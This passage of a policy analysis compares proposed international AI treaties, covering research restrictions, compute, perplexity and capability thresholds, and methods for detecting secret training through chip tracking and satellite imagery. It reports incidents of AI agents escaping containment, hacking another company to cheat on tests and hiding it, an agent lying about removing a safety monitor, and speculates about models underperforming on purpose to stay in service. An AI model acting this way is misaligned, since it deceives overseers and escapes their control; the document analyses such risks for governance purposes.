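Wilson distributes authority more widely. His expert body would include scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives from different parts of the world. It could issue permits, ban technologies, set safety rules and require reports. Dangerous laboratories would have to register, announce certain activities in advance and open their records to international inspectors. States would have to keep the number of such laboratories small enough to oversee. A majority or two-thirds of states could overrule the experts. The same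 kind of vote could amend the treaty for everyone, a procedure Wilson takes from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

A great power could therefore be bound by a rule it voted against. States accepted something similar for a group of industrial chemicals, but it's hard to imagine the United States or China accepting it for a technology that might decide which of them is stronger. Wilson's treaty would be fairer to the rest of the world than the MIRI draft, but those two countries, whose participation matters most, would be less likely to sign it.

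### What follows a violation

Wilson's proposed penalties resemble those in environmental law. A laboratory that broke the safety rules would pay a substantial fine, and a government that failed to regulate its laboratories would be liable for significant damage. He also wants new courts, because ordinary ones handle unlikely catastrophes badly. US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by asking whether it is testable and whether scientists generally accept it. A claim that an experiment might destroy the world can't be tested safely and rarely has general acceptance among scientists. Wilson cites the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example.

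Wilson suggests that each country set up "science courts", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions, or that states create an international court open to complaints from citizens. For certain activities, the developer would have to show that there was no unacceptable risk. Compensation means little after a disaster on the scale he has in mind, so a court would be useful mainly if it could stop a project beforehand.

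The MIRI draft concentrates on states and secret projects. It sets out a process for settling disputes and lists diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans as early responses. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project, a phrase that leaves room for force. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. They would also be the main targets of enforcement because, according to the draft, one superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

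The proposal for a hardwired pause relies more on self-interest. It describes the United States and China as players in a repeated game, in which a country that cheats may gain for a while but loses more later if the agreement collapses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 analysis of compute caps, is less hopeful about material incentives and concludes that the great powers' main reason to comply would be protecting their reputations.

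### Limits on research and publication

A government can count chips, lock them up and later give them back, but people can easily copy ideas, and nobody can withdraw an idea once it is public. Restricting what researchers may investigate and tell one another also intrudes far more on scientific freedom than restricting what people do with certain machines, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

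The proposal would restrict research because limits on compute alone would not be enough. It uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, and a similar advance might come with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods.

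If the compute requirement kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over a ten-year pause. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship, took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. After ten years at that rate, two chips could do the same job in the same time. This is an extreme case, because progress would probably slow if few people could run large experiments. Still, it explains why the authors say in Mint that the length of a feasible pause depends on gains in training efficiency.

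The MIRI draft would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives an example of the second kind: better methods for training a model across scattered sites. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits on research overnight, which might make a scientist's lawful project illegal. Scher and colleagues expect the burden to fall on a small group, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview these researchers, and whistleblowers could report violations.

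Other checks would affect many more people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers AI models that can do restricted research themselves. One possible answer is to have software scan everything users type into such a model and everything it produces. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, scanning would work well only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Enforcing a ban aimed at a few thousand specialists could therefore mean monitoring millions of ordinary conversations.

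Wilson's rules on science are milder. Scientists would receive compulsory training in the risks of their field and belong to professional bodies modelled on American bar associations, which can punish members and require lawyers to report one another's misconduct. The rules would apply equally to public and private research. He doesn't trust scientists to judge their own work, because they want profits and discoveries and fear that rivals will get there first. CERN's own scientists assessed the risks of its Large Hadron Collider, which Wilson acknowledges has caused no catastrophe.

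He would also have an expert committee review sensitive publications. If the risk of releasing a result outweighed the benefit, researchers would have to remove the dangerous details but could publish the rest. His main example is the bird flu virus that scientists modified in 2011 so that it spread easily among ferrets. A US advisory board recommended against making the method public but had no legal power to prevent it.

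Removing details from published papers makes sense for research on a virus, where part of the danger is that a terrorist or an amateur will follow the published instructions. It helps much less with AGI, because the laboratory that makes a discovery can use it without publishing anything. Secrecy might make matters worse, since inspectors looking for forbidden progress would lose one of their best sources of information. A treaty that restricted both research and publication would need to give inspectors access to whatever it kept from the public.

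Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without a treaty, a private company would build superintelligence, putting perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse. This reply is unlikely to convince anyone who thinks superintelligence is remote or impossible. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, because a better way to train a medical AI system may well be a better way to train a general one.

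The hardwired pause leaves more room for science. It suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. This is an attractive compromise, but a country planning to cheat could also use any more efficient methods that researchers published there.

### Who would lose from a freeze

A freeze favours whoever is ahead when it begins. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) collects complaints from smaller companies about slowdowns in general. They were made in September, shortly before the hardwired proposal appeared, but they apply to that proposal too. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He expects the company with the strongest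 model to dominate the market in a freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leading company or close.

Some critics object to companies making such arrangements among themselves. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down. A treaty between governments would presumably avoid that problem, but smaller companies would still be unable to catch up. The hardwired pause proposal concedes that the leading developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevented it. Chips built for a single model would make the problem worse, because customers couldn't switch to a competitor without buying new hardware. The MIRI draft has a similar flaw, because it leaves existing models available but forbids newcomers to train equally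 large ones.

Both designs also depend on the assumption that existing models are safe enough to keep running. That assumption looked safer in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published their draft, than a year later, after AI agents had carried out cyberattacks their operators never intended. *The Closing Window* points out that if developers create a catastrophically dangerous model before an agreement is in place, governments would have to monitor its use as well as further training, even on small clusters. Chips that run only approved models would offer some protection, but only if the approval process caught the danger.

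### How an agreement would end or change

Scher and colleagues would keep their treaty in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of proven success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and an established consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence. They resist a fixed term, such as five years, because nobody knows how hard the problem is and governments could always shorten a long halt. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this safety work. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it, and that more capable ones would bring more of the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

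These conditions leave much to judgement, and with a council that needs consensus, one country could keep the restrictions in place after the other had decided they were unnecessary. The second country might then leave the agreement. The restrictions could instead be lifted gradually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a compute cap that rises whenever the parties meet an agreed condition, so they don't have to choose between a full halt and no limit. The MIRI draft also allows for changes to its thresholds, and its authors propose introducing the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

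A long pause may become harder to maintain over time, even if everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If their stocks of computing power keep growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumed training would need less time to reach the frozen frontier in the fifth year than in the first. The MIRI draft has this weakness because factories would keep supplying ordinary AI chips to monitored data centres. Under the hardwired pause, most of the growth would be in chips that can't train anything new. The threat from secret training would then shrink as the old chips were retired, unless algorithms improved faster.

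## Defining which research is dangerous

Any agreement on AGI research, from a reporting duty to a ban, has to state which projects it covers. The MIRI draft sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, while Wilson would leave the decision to a panel of experts. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that no government could make this distinction well.

### The argument from narrow AI

Goertzel and Pitt began by arguing that narrow AI was already too useful for any government to give up because of a distant danger. Search engines used it to process ordinary language, Wall Street firms traded with it, the US military used it for planning and scheduling, and video games had AI characters. They found it hard to imagine the US government forcing Google and Bing back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997 on the grounds that language processing was a step towards powerful AGI. Banks, they argued, wouldn't abandon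 AI trading while foreign competitors kept it. Even if the law required them to, a hedge fund programmer could quietly replace the permitted statistical formula with machine learning. If governments capped the intelligence of video-game characters, hackers would release illegal modifications, and a subculture of pirate games might develop.

Goertzel and Pitt argue that a law could not easily ban AGI while leaving these narrow systems alone, because the same components serve both. Their own project, OpenCog, was explicitly an attempt to build AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and its developers built some of them largely for that purpose. An inspector examining one of these modules could hardly have told which use it was for.

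They also argue that no rigorous test separates a harmless narrow system from a "proto-AGI", meaning one that represents dramatic partial progress towards human-level intelligence, though they believe the difference between narrow AI and AGI is real. They ask exactly how intelligent a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government should ban it.

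Two groups of experts tried to devise tests. A workshop funded by the US Navy's research office (Laird and colleagues, 2009) reached no clear conclusions. A dozen AGI experts who met later (Adams and colleagues, 2010) did little better. They recommended a looser approach, in which evaluators run several rigorous tests in different settings and then make an overall judgement.

A narrow legal definition would therefore let developers continue the research that leads to AGI by describing it as work on search or customer service. A broad one would prohibit work that is nearly always harmless and is done in almost every part of the economy.

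The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A legislature can choose a line even where the boundary is blurred. Speed limits work even though driving at 51 km/h is barely more dangerous than driving at 49, because speed is easy to measure and people accept that the limit will sometimes be wrong. The two workshops were looking for a scientific test of progress towards human-level intelligence, but a law only needs something measurable that tracks the danger closely enough for the law's mistakes to be tolerable.

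### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. The Act does not ban such models, but the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

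Developers measure their own training compute. They commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of weights in use by the number of tokens in the training data (the short chunks into which they cut text), and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). A regulator can compare the developer's estimate with the number of chips used and how long they ran.

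No experiment has shown where danger begins, and the proposed thresholds vary widely. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Another Senate bill, S. 2938, covers systems above 10^26 operations and would let the energy secretary redefine the category with Congress's approval, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The limit in the MIRI draft is a hundred times lower than the one in S. 2938.

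A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.8 times a year, close to the threefold figure behind the MIRI draft, but the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times.

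If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 after about 2.1 years at g = 3, or about 1.3 years at g = 6, which is slightly above the top of the interval.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP becomes 10^24 | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100 chips, after five years |
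|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 5 × 10^23 | About a year |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4 × 10^22 | About a month |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.3 × 10^21 | About a day |

The last column uses the MIRI draft's figures for 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would let people run without declaring it. The rate of progress is so uncertain that, in five years, such a cluster might need a year or only a day to produce what takes 10^25 FLOP today.

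The rate may also have changed since 2023. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so they left out later gains from training models to reason at length. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Improvement on tasks can also come from larger training runs, so this figure doesn't give a value for g, but it is a reason to take the faster rows of the table seriously. However, some efficiency gains seem to appear only in very large runs. If so, small developers would benefit less than the table implies.

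A compute threshold misses small models built with better methods. It also misses models that reason for longer when people use them, which can add a lot of ability for little extra training. Yet it covers some large models that pose no special danger. A rule that counted only operations would cover a huge weather-forecasting model, though the EU's rule would not, because it applies to general-purpose models. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but every reduction would bring in more universities and small companies.

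### Measured capabilities

Regulators could instead rely on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help somebody make a virus. The company, a nonprofit or a government body might run the tests. According to Common Dreams (2026), Dario Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 includes independent safety tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

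Such tests measure what people fear more directly than compute does. They also resemble the looser approach that the 2010 workshop recommended, in which several evaluations are followed by a judgement. But developers can't test a model before it exists. If creating the system is itself dangerous, testing the finished system is too late, although tests at intervals during training would help.

Tests can miss a dangerous ability because the testers didn't know how to bring it out, or because the model behaves differently under test. During a safety exercise in 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Those agents were cheating to score higher, but a system able to do that could presumably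 also score low on purpose if a low score kept it in service. Tests can also exaggerate danger, because a model may have seen the questions in training, or may succeed at a simplified laboratory task and fail at the real one.

According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to treating a failed test as a reason to stop.

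### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI repeated the idea in a broader proposal eight days later, according to Anews.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to each of those tokens. Here it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means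 better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports log-perplexities from Pachocki's post, measured on internal OpenAI code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now gone below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token has risen from 37 per cent to just over 45 per cent. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent.

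A limit on perplexity wouldn't go out of date the way the EU's compute threshold does, because a better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if its training compute stays the same. Developers can also often forecast a large model's perplexity from smaller runs, so they could apply the limit before training.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
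- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity.
- Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the score can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Near that floor, smaller gains would correspond to larger leaps in ability.

Reasoning poses the most serious problem for a regulator, because a developer could stop exactly at the agreed perplexity and still make its model much more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. The rule could also restrict a model that predicts code extremely well but can't plan or act.

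Scores per token can't be compared directly when models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another's splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but the first scores 1.39 per token and the second 0.69. Scoring per character would solve this. Agreeing on the test text is harder. If it's public, developers can train on it and lower their scores artificially, and if it's secret, somebody has to keep it and test every company's models on it. At present OpenAI measures its own models on its own code.

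PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports further doubts from competitors. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki also didn't set a first limit. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Those gaps matter more if, as his figures suggest, a difference of a few hundredths in the score separates one level of ability from the next.

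### Forbidden activities

A law can also restrict what developers do, regardless of the models they have. The main candidate for restriction is automated AI research, because it could start an intelligence explosion. Amodei's outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Casar wants what he calls a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

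To apply such a rule, inspectors would examine how a company divides its research between people and machines, including who chose the experiments, who wrote the code and how carefully anyone checked it. The company holds these records, so inspectors would need something like the "employee-like access" that Amodei proposes for independent evaluators. The advantage is that nobody has to predict what a model might do or decide whether it counts as AGI. A narrow system that automates AI research can contribute to the same process, so there is no reason to exempt it.

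But automation comes in degrees. Researchers have long used simple programs to search for good training settings, and engineers now ask general models to write and correct their code. A fully automated system would plan, build and train its successor with nobody involved. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is already partway to that stage. A ban on all such automation would cover ordinary programming. If the ban covered only full automation, developers could easily avoid it by having a person approve each step.

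A rule that only required some human involvement would allow nearly all the acceleration it was meant to prevent, because development could still speed up about a hundredfold with people doing one per cent of the work. To prevent this, the rule would have to require a much larger human share, and somebody would have to measure that share.

Amodei's waiting period avoids this measurement, since a regulator only has to check dates. It could still allow dangerous research, because a company could keep automating research with its previous model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. The rule might also delay safety work, because making the next model safer is part of developing it.

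### A legal definition of superintelligence

Sanders and Casar attempt a definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of their bill of the same name. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is roughly the usual definition of AGI. Their press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows this to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

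Whether GPT-6 Astra exceeds human performance across most domains depends on whether it is compared with an average adult or a specialist, and on how a court divides human thought into domains. Neither choice is obvious. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a commentary from 2025, said that the models of the time weren't AGI but admitted, "I don't know why". It suggested several things they might lack, including memory, continuous learning and judgement, but all were debatable. A prosecutor would need clearer criteria. Nobody can safely test the other part of the definition, the ability to disempower humanity.

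In addition to that definition, according to Reason, the bill has a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The table covers five of them, as Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe them.

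| Trait | Evidence about present-day models | A harmless system with a similar trait |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR's estimate for Anthropic | Software that tunes training settings |
| Getting round restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | A tool for testing a company's own security |
| Deceiving humans | An Astra agent's lie about removing a safety monitor | A poker program that bluffs |
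| Modifying its own functions | Weights normally stay fixed in use, but agents can edit the software around them | A spam filter that learns from its mistakes |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors' claim that models can create new viruses | A program that predicts whether a chemical is toxic |

OpenAI disclosed in October that the Astra agent had lied, according to The Vanguard USA. On this evidence, Astra would be illegal under the bill whether or not it is superintelligent. Reason, a libertarian magazine generally hostile to regulation, reaches the same conclusion about today's frontier models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which states that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI", almost the exact wording of the first banned trait.

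Other parts of the bill would make little sense if Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit today's frontier models. The bill would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written its rules, and would then let companies develop them under a charter. If most of those systems already have a forbidden trait, the department would have few to license. Casar has also stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and has welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

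The main definition, by contrast, is too narrow. A system that far surpassed people only at AI research, or only at hacking, wouldn't exceed them across most domains, and by the time it did, it might be too late to stop. The precursor traits fill that gap, but they also cover poker programs that bluff. A regulator with discretion could ignore such cases, but criminal law leaves less room for that. The bill provides for up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. US courts can also refuse to enforce a criminal law if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

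This wording would be even harder to use in a treaty. An American court could eventually settle what "most domains" means in the United States, but Chinese officials would have no reason to accept its ruling.

### The 2012 argument today

When Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012, an AGI project looked much like any other software project. Frontier developers now announce that they are training general models and spend enormous sums doing so. If Astra took 100,000 chips and four months, as Fithian's estimate suggests, its training used very roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold. A trading program or a video-game character uses far less. A government therefore doesn't need to decide where narrow AI ends to regulate the largest projects, and most of the 2012 examples are no longer arguments against a rule.

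The AltaVista example is still somewhat persuasive. Goertzel and Pitt assumed that the valuable systems were narrow and that general ones were still to come. Now people use general models for search, programming and customer service, so restricting them would do some harm even if regulators could define them perfectly. Withdrawing the models already in use would resemble the return to 1997 that seemed absurd. Stopping only larger models would be much less disruptive, since people would lose future benefits but keep the tools they have.

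Goertzel and Pitt also struggled to find any advanced economy that had slowed a technology with a nebulous definition, wide economic benefits, uses in many industries and only speculative long-term risks. The closest case was nuclear power, which had a clear definition, affected a single sector, promised modest benefits and posed immediate risks. Regulators can now use compute to define what they regulate much more clearly than they could in 2012, and the incidents of 2026 make the risks less speculative, but the benefits of AI are spread more widely than ever.

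The definition is also likely to become less clear over time. If efficiency triples each year, others could match Astra with 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 years, and eventually a dangerous project might use no more compute than an ordinary one. Regulators would then depend on capability tests, activity rules or expert judgement, and the 2012 argument applies to these almost in full. That argument is therefore a strong objection to a permanent rule with a fixed compute threshold, but a weak one to a rule for the next few years.

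Combining the measures would help. Regulators could use compute to identify the projects that deserve attention before training begins, then apply capability tests and limits on automated research to those projects. Somebody would still have to revise the thresholds, as the Commission can under the EU's law. The United States and China would have to negotiate every revision, and a country that had discovered a more efficient training method might have to reveal it to show that the limit was too high.

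## Detecting secret development

A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP won't restrain a country that can exceed it without others noticing. The early writers on AGI thought a country probably could. Shulman and Armstrong observed that a nuclear weapon requires rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware. Goertzel and Pitt added that foreign governments can observe a nuclear test from a distance, while a breach of an AGI ban would be much harder to discover. They noted that nuclear controls haven't entirely worked even with that advantage, and thought that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible" once the value of AGI became obvious. The legal scholar John McGinnis and the economist James Miller made similar comparisons.

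Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that to catch violators, the parties to an agreement would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout one another's territory, which would be extremely intrusive. They also pointed out that late detection might be useless. Other states can punish a country that has secretly built a bomb, but a country that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand the punishment.

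Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could do cutting-edge AGI research so cheaply. This was hard to judge in 2015, because nobody knew what an AGI project would need. It is easier now that companies train frontier models on enormous numbers of specialised chips.

### How large a secret project would be

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time during training waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^25 operations (FLOP), the EU's threshold, would take one chip about 290,000 days and 10,000 chips about 29 days.

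Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At a slightly higher 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips would draw roughly 14 MW, about as much as 11,000 American homes. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of chips, using a price of $30,000 per chip.

| Chips | Power | Cost of the chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
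|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | $3 million | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | $30 million | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | $300 million | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $3 billion | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The last column is roughly the scale of GPT-6 Astra. Fithian estimates that Astra's training took less than the table's 9.5 months, presumably because its chips were faster than H100s. A project of that size costs billions of dollars and uses as much electricity as a small city. The early writers were wrong to think that skilled people with ordinary computers could do this kind of work.

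Their argument is stronger against stricter limits. With 1,000 chips, a project could reach the EU's threshold in less than a year and the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Almost any government and many companies and universities could afford the $30 million cost. As algorithms improve, a project would also need fewer chips to do something dangerous.

The MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP is cautious, because it assumes that the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would take 18 days.

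A secret project would need more than the table shows, because developers test ideas in many smaller runs before the final one. A country that hid 1,000 chips while the rest of its industry obeyed the rules would have about one per cent of the chips that Astra needed. That might be enough to modify an existing model dangerously, but overtaking the leading models with so few chips would be slow.

### Finding undeclared sites

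In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what size detection begins to fail. They divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. As the threshold falls, finding undeclared chips becomes hard first, because in the other two tasks the inspectors already know which chips to watch.

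Satellites can find the largest sites without the country's help. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it produces so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Only about 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of the very largest. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 chips has nothing on the outside to distinguish it from other buildings.

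Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 or more chips are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their main evidence is an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Four is very few, and they acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If a state is actively concealing its work, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

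At most, electricity records provide a list of places to investigate, and only if the local power company cooperates. The company can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Data centres above 0.1 MW are harder to find because there are between 10,000 and 30,000 of them, among millions of ordinary businesses that use that much electricity.

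Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so a search for one huge data centre could miss the project. Chips are also easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and dominates the process that packages them with their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

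AI depends on frontier chips, a scarce and identifiable input, which considerably weakens the contrast with nuclear weapons. The supply of these chips is in some ways more concentrated than that of uranium, which many countries mine. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared building. If governments lost confidence in the system, they could stop production at a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because the work is so large and complex.

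The chips that companies have already sold are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the others to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

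Those million chips are surely scattered among many owners, and most of them probably do ordinary commercial work. But one per cent of them would be enough for a 10,000-chip cluster, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in a month. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only 15 per cent of the world total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources.

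Tracking should work better over time. Once every new chip goes to a declared site, the undeclared stock can't grow, and the chips in it will eventually fail or become obsolete. An agreement is therefore easiest to break in its first years. Governments could improve their chances of detecting secret development by keeping better records of chip sales now, even if they don't intend to sign a treaty soon. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only dedicated AI chips and leave open whether large numbers of gaming chips could do the same job.

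### Checking what declared chips do

Locating a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors have to confirm:

- The developer really did what it declared.
- What it declared is within the rules.
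- The declared chips did nothing else.
- There are no undeclared clusters.

A cheat needs only one of these checks to fail, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest check. For instance, excellent monitoring inside declared data centres is of limited use if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that, if they worked fully, could confirm all four claims without the other layers. One layer uses features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people. The proposal covers activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. It comes from a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, which draws on 18 interviews with experts and had not been peer reviewed.

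The simplest checks use no new technology and don't count as a full layer. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none are removed. If inspectors aren't sure what a group of chips is doing, they can demand that the operator switch the chips off, and the inspectors can then verify that they stay off. This method is crude but works, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on it as a last resort.

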